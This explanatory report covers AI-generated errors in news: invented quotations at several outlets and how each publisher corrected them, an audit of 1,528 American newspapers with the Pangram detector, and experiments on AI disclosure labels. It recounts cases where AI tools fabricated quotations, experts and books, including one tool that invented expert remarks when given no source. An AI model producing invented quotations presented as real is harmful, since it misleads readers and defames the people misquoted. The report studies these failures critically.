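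Tobitt reports that Vandermeersch had realised late in 2025 that two articles contained invented quotations but had not corrected them. Some of his posts had also run in the *Sunday Independent* and the *Belfast Telegraph*, whose editors had reported to him until that autumn. He apparently did not warn them, and both newspapers removed the articles only after the story broke. His apology does not identify any of the 15 posts or any of the people misquoted, so subscribers have to follow its link to NRC's article to find out which quotations to disregard.

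### The experts in *Berlingske*

In May 2026 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* covered an economic report on whether it was more cost-effective to protect drinking water by treating it or by banning pesticide spraying. The article quoted three experts. A journalist at another newspaper, *Information*, could not find two of them, and the third had never spoken to *Berlingske*, according to Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*.

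The reporter had used an internal AI tool that was supposed to summarise expert quotations from an earlier *Berlingske* article. According to Tobitt, the tool didn't receive that article, so it made up the results. Milltown's empty attendance field was the same problem on a smaller scale. The tool should have abstained when it had nothing to summarise, and the reporter should have noticed that the experts didn't come from any article.

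*Berlingske* cut a seven-paragraph section, corrected two quotations and suspended the reporter. Tom Jensen, the editor-in-chief, said that the newspaper does not allow AI to write its articles and requires a journalist to work through anything its tools produce. An outside consultant reviewed the reporter's other articles since the start of the year. The consultant found no further errors from misuse of AI, but found small, unrelated errors in four articles, according to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026). *Berlingske* promised to correct those errors and apologised to readers again. The reporter was free to return to work in June, as Greger (2026) reports in *Berlingske-journalist får komme tilbake på jobb*.

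This was the most thorough of the four responses. An outsider has less reason than the newspaper to overlook further problems, and *Berlingske* published the result even though it revealed new errors.

### How a summary turns into a quotation

A language model asked to repeat a sentence from a web page may change the wording, because it writes the sentence anew instead of copying it. It can also invent quotations. News articles often follow a politician's name with a quotation mark and a forceful statement, and a model can generate both, producing a false quotation that looks just like a real one.

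The difference is even harder to see in the writer's notes, because a sentence in an outline with quotation marks and a name beside it looks like the quotations the writer copied by hand. Edwards relied on his notes, and his co-author, Kyle Orland, relied on Edwards, so neither went back to the blog.

Invented quotations can also be more tempting than real ones. The false quotation attributed to Poilievre is short and angry, so a reporter looking for a lively line would prefer it to his actual remark about petitions, which is long and procedural.

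A simple program could catch many of these errors by searching the source for each passage in quotation marks and holding the article if any passage had no match. It would have flagged the quotations attributed to Shambaugh. Checking the words attributed to Poilievre would first have required a reliable transcript of the video. *Berlingske*'s reporter would have had no source to give the program, and that alone should have been enough warning. The program would also wrongly flag translated quotations.

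A search for the quoted words would miss real words used in the wrong context. Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors* describes how the newsletter One Sheet quoted the media writer Brian Stelter on the difference between "internet whispers and investigative reports". One Sheet applied the phrase to one news story when Stelter had been writing about another, but a search would still have found his exact words.

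### Ars Technica's new rule

Ars Technica already banned AI-generated material unless it was labeled and used as a demonstration. But the ban did not clearly cover using AI to collect quotations. Edwards could have thought that the article complied because he and Orland had written the text themselves.

Under the revised guidelines, which Tobitt quotes, anything the site attributes to a named source must come from the reporter's own engagement with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents. Reporters may not use AI to "generate, extract, or summarise material that is then attributed to a named source". These rules apply to paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views as well as to direct quotations, so they would also have covered the misstatement of Poilievre's position.

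The rule seems to let a reporter ask an AI tool where to find a speech, as long as the reporter then watches it. The rule is less clear about automatic transcription, because software that turns speech into text arguably "extracts" material. Cyca, who opposes the use of generative AI in journalism, uses transcription software to find a passage in an interview and then transcribes the passage by hand. Going back to the recording in this way meets the purpose of the rule.

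Mediahuis's guidelines already required direct quotations to be the actual words spoken, and *Berlingske*'s already prohibited what its reporter did, so better-worded rules won't help if reporters ignore them. Editors would enforce the rules better by asking to see the source of each quotation than by sending another memo.

### What readers could learn afterwards

The table compares these four responses with five others. The last column is about readers who saw the original version and later return to the page or look for an explanation.

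| Publisher | Error | Response | What an early reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times*, April 2026 | Invented quotation | New quotation and a note naming AI | Which remark was false and what Poilievre said |
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | Invented quotations | Article removed, separate note naming AI | That the quotations were false |
| Vandermeersch, 2025–2026 | Unverifiable quotations in 15 posts | Apology naming AI tools | That some quotations were false, with details in NRC |
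| *Berlingske*, May 2026 | Invented experts and quotations | Section cut, quotations corrected, AI named publicly | What went wrong and what a wider review found |
| *Chicago Sun-Times*, May 2025 | Invented books | Section removed from the digital edition, public statement | That nobody in the newsroom had reviewed the list |
| *Politiken*, May 2025 | Wrong facts about an author | Facts corrected, note naming AI | That there were errors, but not which facts were wrong |
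| *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland*, October 2025 | Disputed quotations | Article removed, apology without mention of AI | That the quotations were probably fabricated |
| *The Telegraph*, May 2026 | Stray editing suggestion | Paragraph deleted, apparently without a note | Nothing |
| *Washington Sun*, December 2026 | AI use against its policy | Some articles removed, others edited | That some recent articles broke the policy |

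The *Sun-Times* error was a summer reading list that included nonexistent books. A freelancer had used AI to create it for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published it too. Tobitt reports that the *Sun-Times* admitted printing the section without editorial review and without telling readers that it came from outside. The newspaper now requires such material to meet its own standards and to carry the supplier's name. Removing the section from the digital edition did not inform people who had the printed newspaper, so the public statement mattered more.

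The Danish newspaper *Politiken* named AI in its correction of a fact box that had listed an author's prizes and books incorrectly, but its explanation was confusing. The correction linked the errors to tests of new tools based on the newspaper's own archive. But the editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, told a trade publication that someone had used an open AI tool instead of the newspaper's fact-box tool. Readers of the correction would therefore blame the wrong software. The correction also didn't list the prizes the author had won.

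A notice can be useful without mentioning AI. In 2025 several publications removed articles by a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee after an investigation by The Local, a Toronto magazine. *The Guardian* said only that it had removed its article for "editorial standards reasons", which did not explain what was wrong. The *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland* told readers that the quotations were probably fabricated and apologised to the people quoted. Neither publication mentioned AI in its notice, but readers of the *Journal* learned not to trust the quotations. The *Journal* may have had no proof of how the quotations were produced, and an editor should not name a cause without evidence.

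When a newspaper knows what caused an error, saying so helps readers judge the article's other quotations. If a reporter misheard one word, the others are probably sound, but if an AI tool supplied a quotation, readers have reason to doubt any others the reporter obtained in the same way. Blaming AI can become an excuse, which The New York Times avoided by also saying what the reporter should have done.

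There is good reason to remove an article quickly, because removal stops the page from spreading a false quotation further. Edwards said he asked for the article to be removed because he was too ill to fix it that day. Permanent removal is harder to defend. Aftermath objects that publications normally correct inaccurate stories instead of deleting them, and the rest of the Shambaugh article may have been accurate. A publisher that must remove the text can at least leave an explanation at the same address.

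Removal makes even less sense when the only known problem is that a writer broke a rule about AI. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* learned that a Harvard professor had used AI to condense an opinion article. Readers can still judge the argument for themselves because the newspaper left the article up, with a note at the top saying what the professor had done and that the newspaper's code prohibited it. *The Sydney Morning Herald* removed an academic's AI-written article, and in June two German outlets deleted articles over undisclosed AI use, according to DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026).

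The *Washington Sun*, an American news outlet, edited some articles to remove "any suspected AI-generated content" and replaced at least one with an editor's note, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026). The word "suspected" suggests that the outlet was not sure which sentences AI had written. If so, it may have deleted true statements and kept false ones, since removing AI-written text is different from checking facts.

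*The Telegraph* deleted a paragraph, evidently produced by an AI tool, that offered extra subheadings to "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". The edit removed a sign of how the newspaper had made the article, though it didn't conceal a factual error. *The Telegraph* declined to comment. The silent edit to *The Sacramento Bee*'s Swalwell article was more serious because the missing line concerned an allegation of assault.

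A good correction identifies the false statement, gives the true one and explains the cause. It should also say how long the error was online, so that people can tell whether they saw it. For the Poilievre article, it could read:

> From 14 April to 1 May, this article quoted Pierre Poilievre as telling "turncoats" to resign. He did not say this. Our reporter asked an AI tool for his recent remarks and did not check its answer against the video. In an April speech, Poilievre said that voters should be able to petition to remove members who switch parties.

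Repeating the whole false quotation would give search engines and AI tools another copy to find, and readers can recognise it from a single distinctive word.

A 2024 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that a free press must be able to find and fix its own mistakes, and that generative AI threatens this ability because much about how it works is unknown. *The New York Times*, for example, could not have shown why its tool produced the word "turncoats", and it would not tell Cyca which tool the reporter had used. But a newsroom can correct a quotation and change its checks without understanding the model, as *Berlingske* did. It only needs to know what the reporter asked for and which source the reporter didn't open.

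### Contributors who do not exist

King Features had a strict policy against AI-generated content, but the freelancer who made the reading list did not disclose having used AI. Any disclosure rule depends on the honesty of the person who submits the text, and some contributors lie even about who they are. In 2025 Wired and Business Insider published articles by "Margaux Blanchard", whose stories featured people Press Gazette could not trace. Wired became suspicious after an unusual request for payment, and Business Insider removed 38 essays over doubts about their authors or truthfulness. In 2026 *Science* discovered that someone impersonating a real journalist, Caroline Williams, had written an article it had published three months earlier. OpenAI found that people using ChatGPT accounts originating in Iran had placed almost 100 articles under seven false names. Les Perreaux, the editor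 of the Canadian magazine Policy Options, had accepted an article by an apparently invented writer partly because other outlets had published him, which Perreaux called a "trust cascade". Asking such contributors whether they used AI is pointless. The *Ottawa Citizen*, which published the same writer, now requires new opinion contributors to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photograph.

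### Why exposed cases give no error rate

Invented quotations may be common in AI-assisted journalism, but a list of scandals can't show how common they are. The list contains only the errors that someone found and made public, and nobody knows how many articles reporters produced with similar tools. If the list grows from 10 cases one year to 30 the next, reporters may have become more careless, or readers may have started checking more.

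The known cases are also the easier ones to expose, because anyone could check the quotations against Poilievre's public speeches or Shambaugh's blog. If a reporter invents a line from a private telephone call, perhaps only the other person on the call can tell, and that person may not notice or may prefer the invented version. Cyca also suggests that some sources will not want to challenge a powerful newspaper, and that journalists may keep quiet about a possible future employer.

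NRC's investigation does allow a rate to be calculated. Fifteen of 53 posts is 28%, which is alarming for that newsletter. But that figure covers one writer who was experimenting heavily with AI, and a quotation that NRC could not find was not necessarily invented. To estimate the rate for newspapers in general, someone would have to check every quotation in a random sample of articles, including many that nobody had complained about.

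## An audit of 1,528 American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) studied how common AI-written news is by examining ordinary newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 rather than exposed cases. They started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 they could reach that had a working RSS feed, a list of a site's newest articles that other software can read. About twice a week from mid-June to mid-September, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each site, 186,507 in total. They also collected 44,803 opinion pieces published since August 2022 by *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

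They ran all of these through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the newspaper articles, labelling 5.2% as fully AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning partly AI-generated.

### What a detector does

Pangram splits an article into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines the results into a score and a label. Its makers trained it to distinguish AI writing from human writing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested both Pangram and its rival GPTZero, GPTZero relies on how predictable the wording is and whether that predictability stays the same from passage to passage.

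A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. Lowering the score at which it flags a text reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Early detectors often mistook human writing for AI writing. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. Error rates still vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared several on the same academic texts from before ChatGPT, and their false positive rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%. A report that "an AI detector" flagged an article therefore means little unless it names the detector.

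Pangram does well in independent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, measured a false positive rate of 0.08% on news. The study used only 300 human-written news articles, and 0.08% of 300 is about a quarter of an article, so the figure is presumably an average over several runs. Even a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have about a 5% chance of classifying all 300 correctly. The test is good evidence that Pangram's rate is low, but the sample is too small to estimate it precisely.

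### Where the flagged articles appeared

The overall share of 9.1% hides large differences between newspapers.

| Group | Share of articles flagged |
|---|---|
| Print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Print circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | over 15% each |
| Owned by Nash Holdings or Hearst | under 1% each |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

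Most small newspapers don't use a lot of AI, although the first two rows could suggest that they do. When Russell and colleagues calculated a separate share for each newspaper, the smaller ones averaged 8.5%, but half of them were below 2.9%. A minority of heavy users raised the average, including some newspapers where Pangram flagged every article. Only 24 newspapers had a known circulation above 100,000, and half of those had shares below 1.8%. The circulation figures come mostly from 2019 and cover about half of the newspapers.

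Weather articles had the highest average AI score, at 27.7%, followed by science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%). Crime, religion and war were all near 5%. Newsrooms automated weather first, but weather made up less than 1% of the articles. Even if AI had written every weather article, they would account for less than one of the 9.1 percentage points.

Owners also differ in which subjects they use AI for. At Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports. At Boone Newsmedia, it flagged 67.7% of science and technology articles and 55.7% of lifestyle and leisure articles, which are much harder to write from a table of numbers than weather reports are.

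Most of the flagged articles in other languages were in Spanish. Russell and colleagues tested whether this was because Pangram was wrongly flagging articles that reporters had written in English and newspapers had translated by machine. They had a language model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Of the 100 that Pangram had labelled human-written in English, it flagged only four after translation into Spanish, far too few to explain a share of 31%. In most languages, translation made Pangram more likely to miss AI text. However, they tested only one translation system, and the ones newspapers use might leave different traces.

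### Guest writers on the opinion pages

At the three national newspapers, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces in summer 2025 and 0.71% of other articles. The gap was widest at *The Washington Post* (5.51% against 0.55%) and narrowest at *The New York Times* (2.94% against 1.80%). About 86% of the flagged texts in both groups were mixed.

The rate for regular opinion columnists was below 0.5%. Most of the flagged pieces came from occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists, who don't work in the newsroom and may never have read its rules. An AI policy that covers only staff therefore misses the people most likely to need one. Russell and colleagues recommend asking outside contributors, when they submit an article, to state how they used AI.

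The flagged share of opinion pieces rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, which Russell and colleagues describe as a 25-fold increase. The rise is real, but the multiple means little because the 2022 figure was probably almost entirely false positives. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, so the true starting point was close to zero.

### How many flags were false alarms

Those early opinion pieces provide the study's best check on the detector. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 published before December 2022, a false positive rate of 0.10%. Its makers estimate a rate of about 0.001% for news, a hundred times lower. Because there were only five false positives, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.04% and 0.23%.

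The number of false alarms to expect is roughly

false alarms = false positive rate × number of articles

This slightly overstates the number, because some of the articles really are AI-written and can't be false alarms. Dividing by the number of flagged articles gives the share of flags that are wrong. The count of 428 flagged opinion pieces comes from Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?*

| | Articles | Flagged | Expected false alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
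|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 186,507 | 17,059 | 187 | 1% |
| Opinion pieces, 2022–2025 | 44,803 | 428 | 45 | 10% |
| Opinion pieces, summer 2025 | 3,420 | 156 | 3 | 2% |

The detector and its false positive rate are the same in every row. The last column differs because the detector finds fewer true cases when little of the text is AI-generated, but raises false alarms at the same rate. At a false positive rate of 0.23%, the upper end of the plausible range, nearly a quarter of the 428 flagged opinion pieces would be false alarms, compared with 2.5% of the flagged newspaper articles.

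In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer describes being accused of using AI for part of an old post written without it. Pangram had labelled the passage 100% AI-written with high confidence, and deBoer got the same result. An error rate of one in a thousand is excellent for estimating how much AI text newspapers publish. It is less reassuring for an individual writer, because every flag on someone who never uses AI is wrong. This is presumably why Russell and colleagues warn against using their results to accuse individuals.

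The estimate of 1% assumes that Pangram is as accurate on local newspaper articles as on essays in *The Wall Street Journal*, which may not be true. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a later version of Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. It wrongly labelled at most 0.1% of them as AI, but the error rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%, depending on the year, when "mixed" labels were also counted. If the error rate on local news were 2.8%, most of the 17,059 flags would still be right, but about 5,200 (31%) would be false alarms.

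Pangram can probably classify local reporting without much difficulty. Russell and colleagues also gathered 20,132 articles by ten reporters who had several flagged articles in 2025 and had been writing since before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged almost none of their work from before November 2022, then 15.7% of it in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. If these reporters' normal style had confused the detector, it would have flagged their old articles too. None of the ten disclosed using AI. The researchers wrote to those with public email addresses, and none replied.

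### Missed articles and the meaning of "mixed"

The true share of AI-written articles could also be higher than 9.1%. In Epoch AI's test in June 2026, a newer version of Pangram caught all 297 passages that language models had written from a simple instruction, but missed 10% of the passages in which the models imitated an author's style after seeing five samples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by one model and 79.8% of those by another.

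If Pangram missed one AI-written newspaper article in five, the true share would be about 11%:

(9.1% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.8 − 0.001) ≈ 11.3%

Nakajima and Mizuno's result matters more for tracking the trend. The audit continues online, and AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026) reports that the team has added articles up to June 2026 and rescored every article with Pangram 3.3. If the flagged share later falls, reporters may be using AI less, or they may have switched to a model that Pangram doesn't recognise.

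The mixed articles are a more basic problem, because nobody knows what AI did in them. A reporter may have asked a language model to write half the article or only to tidy the grammar. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that Pangram flagged 42.56% of human-written texts after a language model had made "extremely minor" edits to them. A quotation from a source can also cause a flag. Russell and colleagues found a *Calexico Chronicle* article that seems human-written except for a quoted statement, which AI seems to have generated, probably before the reporter received it.

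The "mixed" category may also include wholly human-written or wholly machine-written articles that Pangram could not classify with confidence. Pangram returns more detailed labels than the three in the study, and Russell and colleagues put "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI" under "mixed". The 5.2% of articles labelled fully AI-generated is therefore a much clearer finding than the 9.1%.

### The detector's makers among the authors

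Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* points out that four of the study's authors worked for Pangram. Two of them, Max Spero and Bradley Emi, founded the company. A company that sells AI detection benefits when a study finds that AI text is widespread and that publishers don't disclose it. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the newsletter platform Substack has since begun letting readers scan posts with Pangram, and that the company raised nine million dollars in July.

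This is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflict of interest, and in Epoch AI's test Pangram flagged none of 495 human-written passages. The check on old opinion pieces is also hard to bias, because the publication dates are public and other researchers can repeat it.

The comparison with GPTZero is less reassuring. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 500 it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of the human-written articles but only 392 of the AI-generated ones. Russell and colleagues suggest that the detectors treat mixed text differently, but they counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI, so GPTZero must have labelled the other 108 articles as human.

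If GPTZero was right about all 108, the share of fully AI-generated articles would fall from 5.2% to about 4.1%, which is still a lot. But Pangram's false positive rate would also have to be above 1%, ten times its rate on the old opinion pieces, so GPTZero probably missed most of the 108. That is a little surprising, because GPTZero missed less than 2% of AI-written news in Jabarian and Imas's test. But their test used text straight from a language model, while newspaper editors may have changed the AI-written text before publishing it.

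### Seven disclosures in 200 articles

Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any disclosure. They found none in 193 of them (96.5%). Allowing for chance, the true share without a disclosure is probably between 93% and 98%.

They also searched each newspaper's website for a general policy on AI:

| Public policy | Newspapers |
|---|---|
| Allows AI | 12 |
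| Prohibits AI | 2 |
| None found | 186 |

The study's figure of 94.0% for publishers that did not disclose AI use includes the 186 newspapers without a policy and the two with bans. It covers general policies, not labels on articles, so the 96.5% figure is more useful.

In its abstract, the conference version, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026), reports five disclosures in a smaller check of 100 articles. According to Pangram, all five were on weather forecasts and air-quality alerts. These are probably among the safest uses of AI in a newspaper, since the facts come from an official feed. A reader who judged AI-written news by the labelled articles would get too favourable an impression of the rest.

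The two newspapers that prohibit AI were the *New York Post* and *The Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper whose policy says that editors can fire staff for using it. Each had one flagged article, which is poor evidence that anyone there broke the rules. About 1% of flags are false alarms, so a sample of 200 flags should contain about two, and false alarms make up a larger share of the flags at a newspaper that uses little AI.

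Not all of the 193 articles without a disclosure necessarily needed one. If AI only corrected the spelling, few readers would expect a disclosure, and the detector can't identify those articles. Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers publish three lists: uses of AI that need no disclosure (such as grammar checks), uses that need one (such as summaries and deeper rewrites), and uses that they forbid (such as full article generation). They also want reporters to keep notes of how they used AI, because otherwise an editor would have to reconstruct it afterwards.

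Taking one article from each newspaper gives a newspaper with one flagged article the same weight as one with hundreds. A chain that labels all its automated weather reports could therefore raise the share of AI articles with labels well above 3.5% with little effect on this sample. A heavy user of AI that never labels its articles would lower that share.

### Errors in 41 articles out of 100

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones, counting any factual inaccuracy as a hallucination, whether a person or a model wrote it.

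*The Advocate-Messenger* said in an article about its own history that it printed five days a week, when it printed twice a week. The *Santa Fe Reporter* said a programme due to end in 2027 would end in 2030. In the *Suncoast News*, most of the quotations from a Board of Commissioners meeting did not match the transcript. The same kind of error embarrassed *The New York Times* and Ars Technica.

It can be hard to tell who made a mistake. The *LA Sentinel*, for example, printed that 52% of adult women in the United States were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19%. The sentence begins "We know that", as if someone was speaking, so the newspaper may have faithfully quoted a speaker who got the number wrong. The same article referred to "former President Trump" in 2025, a mistake more typical of a language model whose training data ended before Trump returned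 to office.

With samples of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be between 32% and 51% for AI-labelled articles and between 2% and 11% for human-labelled ones. These ranges are far apart, so the gap is not an accident of sampling, but its size is much less certain. Russell and colleagues report that errors were 8.2 times as likely in AI-labelled articles, but the data are compatible with anything from about 3 to 20 times. If the reviewers knew which articles Pangram had flagged, they may have looked harder for mistakes in those.

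The gap does not show that AI caused the errors. Flagged articles are more common at certain newspapers, which may have fewer editors and make more mistakes whoever does the writing. Flagged articles are also more common in science and health than in crime or religion, and science and health articles contain many figures that a reviewer can check. If differences between newspapers explained the whole gap, flagged articles would have to come from newspapers that make errors in about 41% of everything they publish. At most 12% of the human-labelled articles could come from such newspapers, because 12% × 41% already equals the 5% error rate that the reviewers found in human-labelled articles. That is possible, though a reporter at *The Advocate-Messenger* seems unlikely to get wrong how often the newspaper comes out. A better test would compare flagged and unflagged articles on the same topic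 from the same newspaper.

If AI-written articles are wrong more often, readers have reason to trust them less, even if the cause is that careless newspapers publish them. But an editor deciding whether to use a language model needs to know the cause.

Error rates depend on the material the model was given, who edited the result and how closely the reviewers looked, so the 41% error rate does not apply to language models in general. The manual check in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, for example, found signs of hallucination in about 3% of articles.

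### A twentieth of the articles, a third of the flawed ones

Combining the error rates with the shares of each kind of article gives a rough idea of how much AI adds to the errors in newspapers. The reviewers did not check mixed articles, so this calculation leaves them out. Of every 10,000 articles in the audit, Pangram labelled about 524 as AI-generated and 9,085 as human-written:

- AI-generated articles with an error: 524 × 0.41 ≈ 215
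- Human-written articles with an error: 9,085 × 0.05 ≈ 454
- AI's share of the flawed articles: 215 ÷ (215 + 454) ≈ 32%

So AI-generated articles made up about a twentieth of the total but about a third of those with a hallucinated claim. This assumes that Pangram's labels are right and that each sample of 100 is typical of its group. It counts an article with one wrong date the same as one full of invented quotations. The result is also very sensitive to the error rate for human-written articles, which rests on just five cases:

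| Error rate, human-written | Flawed human-written articles | Flawed AI-generated articles | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 182 | 215 | 54% |
| 5% | 454 | 215 | 32% |
| 11% | 999 | 215 | 18% |

Including the mixed articles would make less difference. If their error rate were between 5% and 41%, they would add 20 to 160 flawed articles, and fully AI-generated articles would still account for more than a quarter of all flawed articles.

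The central estimate is that people wrote about two-thirds of the articles with errors, so a reader who distrusted only AI-written news would still believe most of those articles.

### What an unlabelled article tells a reader

Mohit Iyyer, the study's senior author, told the university's news site that readers generally can't know whether a person or AI wrote what they are reading (Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*). If every newspaper labelled its AI-written articles, readers could infer that an article without a label was written by a person.

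How much a missing label reveals depends on the share of AI articles that carry one. Take the audit's figure of 9.1% and suppose that no human-written article has an AI label. If 3.5% of the AI articles have labels, the other 96.5% are mixed in with all the human-written ones:

(9.1 × 0.965) ÷ (9.1 × 0.965 + 90.9) ≈ 8.8%

Before looking for a label, a reader should put the chance that AI contributed to an article at 9.1%. After finding none, the reader should lower it to 8.8%. The same calculation with other labelling rates gives:

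| Share of AI articles with a label | Chance that an unlabelled article used AI |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Even if half of all AI-generated articles had labels, a missing label would only reduce the chance that an article was AI-generated by about half. Readers who have seen a few labels may still assume that a reporter wrote every article without one.

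In 2025, the newspaper an article appeared in was a better clue to AI use than the absence of a disclosure label. Articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 were flagged for AI use 1.7% of the time, compared with 31% for articles in languages other than English. Few readers know these figures, and judging articles by them would be unfair to the many small newspapers that use no AI.

Readers could infer more from a missing label if the newspaper had publicly promised to label AI-written articles and kept that promise. Of the 200 newspapers in the disclosure check, 186 had no public policy, so they had made no such promise. The wording of a policy also matters. Cleveland.com usually puts only the reporter's name on machine-drafted stories, so readers there cannot tell from a missing AI label whether a machine wrote the sentences.

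## Tests of AI labels on news articles

Few readers can be used to AI labels, because newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. Most evidence about how people react to the labels comes from experiments in which some participants read a text with an AI label and others read the same text without one. The byline experiments usually compared a machine's name with a journalist's. Publishers today more often choose between an AI label and no disclosure, and the newer experiments compare those two options.

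Tests of AI labels on news articles measure several things that are easy to confuse: trust in the publisher, belief in the article, whether the article changes readers' opinions, and whether readers check its sources. A label can affect one of these without affecting the others.

### Readers want labels but trust labelled outlets less

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon asked 1,483 Americans to read one of three articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the US president's son. HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up, had generated all three with software it calls "fully autonomous". Each article appeared under the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. About half of the participants saw a label above the first paragraph explaining that the outlet had used AI to generate the article. About half, chosen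 separately, saw a list of links at the end to the reports the software had drawn on.

The label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a small effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation. It hardly changed opinions of the article itself. The average accuracy rating was 2.06 without the label and 2.03 with it, on a four-point scale, and fairness ratings were just as close. Someone can find nothing wrong with an article and still think less of an outlet that lets software write the news, since its next article may be worse.

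Trust fell most among people who had trusted the news most beforehand and those who did well on a short quiz about how newsrooms work. People who distrusted the news altogether showed no change, perhaps because they had little trust left to lose. When the article came with a list of its sources, the label reduced trust in the outlet little or not at all.

Toff and Simon then asked whether news organisations should alert readers when they use AI. Of the participants who had seen no label, 81% said yes, as did 84% of those who had seen one. Most of the others said they didn't need to know as long as the outlet stood by its reporting. Toff and Simon call the combination a "dilemma of AI disclosure", and publishers do face one. There is less of a contradiction for readers, who may want AI use disclosed for the same reason they want ingredients listed on a packet, so that they can avoid products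 they object to.

Trusting News, an American organisation that trains journalists, ran a larger set of trials with Toff and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, and reported the results in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. The newsrooms put disclosures on real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Most of the disclosures explained that a journalist had reviewed the AI's work. Of the respondents, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to.

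These percentages are poor evidence about readers in general. People chose whether to answer, four-fifths of those who did had a university degree, and 30% thought newsrooms should never use AI. They were also reporting how their own trust had changed, and people may not know this about themselves.

Two experiments with paid volunteers avoid both problems. In the first, 3,995 Americans read stories from a nonexistent outlet, with or without a disclosure of AI use. Trust in the outlet fell slightly when the disclosure was about using AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents. It also fell when the disclosure was about using AI to write the first draft, but that drop could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, 2,008 people read stories from Swiss Info and USA Today, with disclosures that linked to each outlet's AI policy. Trust fell for AI-assisted summaries, though again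 possibly by chance, and hardly changed for translations.

Readers judging by risk would have worried less about transcription than about a machine-written draft. Differences this small may mean nothing, but Trusting News similarly concluded from all its trials that people reacted more to learning that AI was involved than to any explanation of how it was used. The milder results of the second experiment could be due to the familiar names, the policy links or the more harmless tasks. These all changed at once, so nobody can say which one helped.

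The penalty for disclosing AI use also appears outside news. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether they disclosed it voluntarily or because they had to.

### Belief in true and false claims

A label could lower trust in an outlet and still help readers avoid errors, so trust is a poor measure of the label's usefulness. Two experiments included both true and false items, so they directly measured how well readers could tell them apart.

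In the first study of *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 16 headlines to 1,976 Americans. Half were true headlines from mainstream outlets, and half were false headlines from fact-checking sites. Each appeared either in its original wording or in a version by ChatGPT. Without labels, participants who judged accuracy on a six-point scale rated the true headlines 1.32 points higher than the false ones.

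Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so discernment, the gap between the ratings of true and false headlines, stayed at about 1.32.

Another group saw the word "False" on the false headlines only. The label lowered belief in those headlines by 0.58 points and did not change belief in the true ones, which raised discernment to 1.90. The comparison is more useful to a social media company than to a newspaper, which should correct an article it knows to be false rather than label it.

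Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, got a much worse result. In spring 2024 they showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and health, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, four from expert articles debunking rumours and four from the rumours themselves. The researchers randomly varied whether each post had a red line at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated credibility from 1 to 5.

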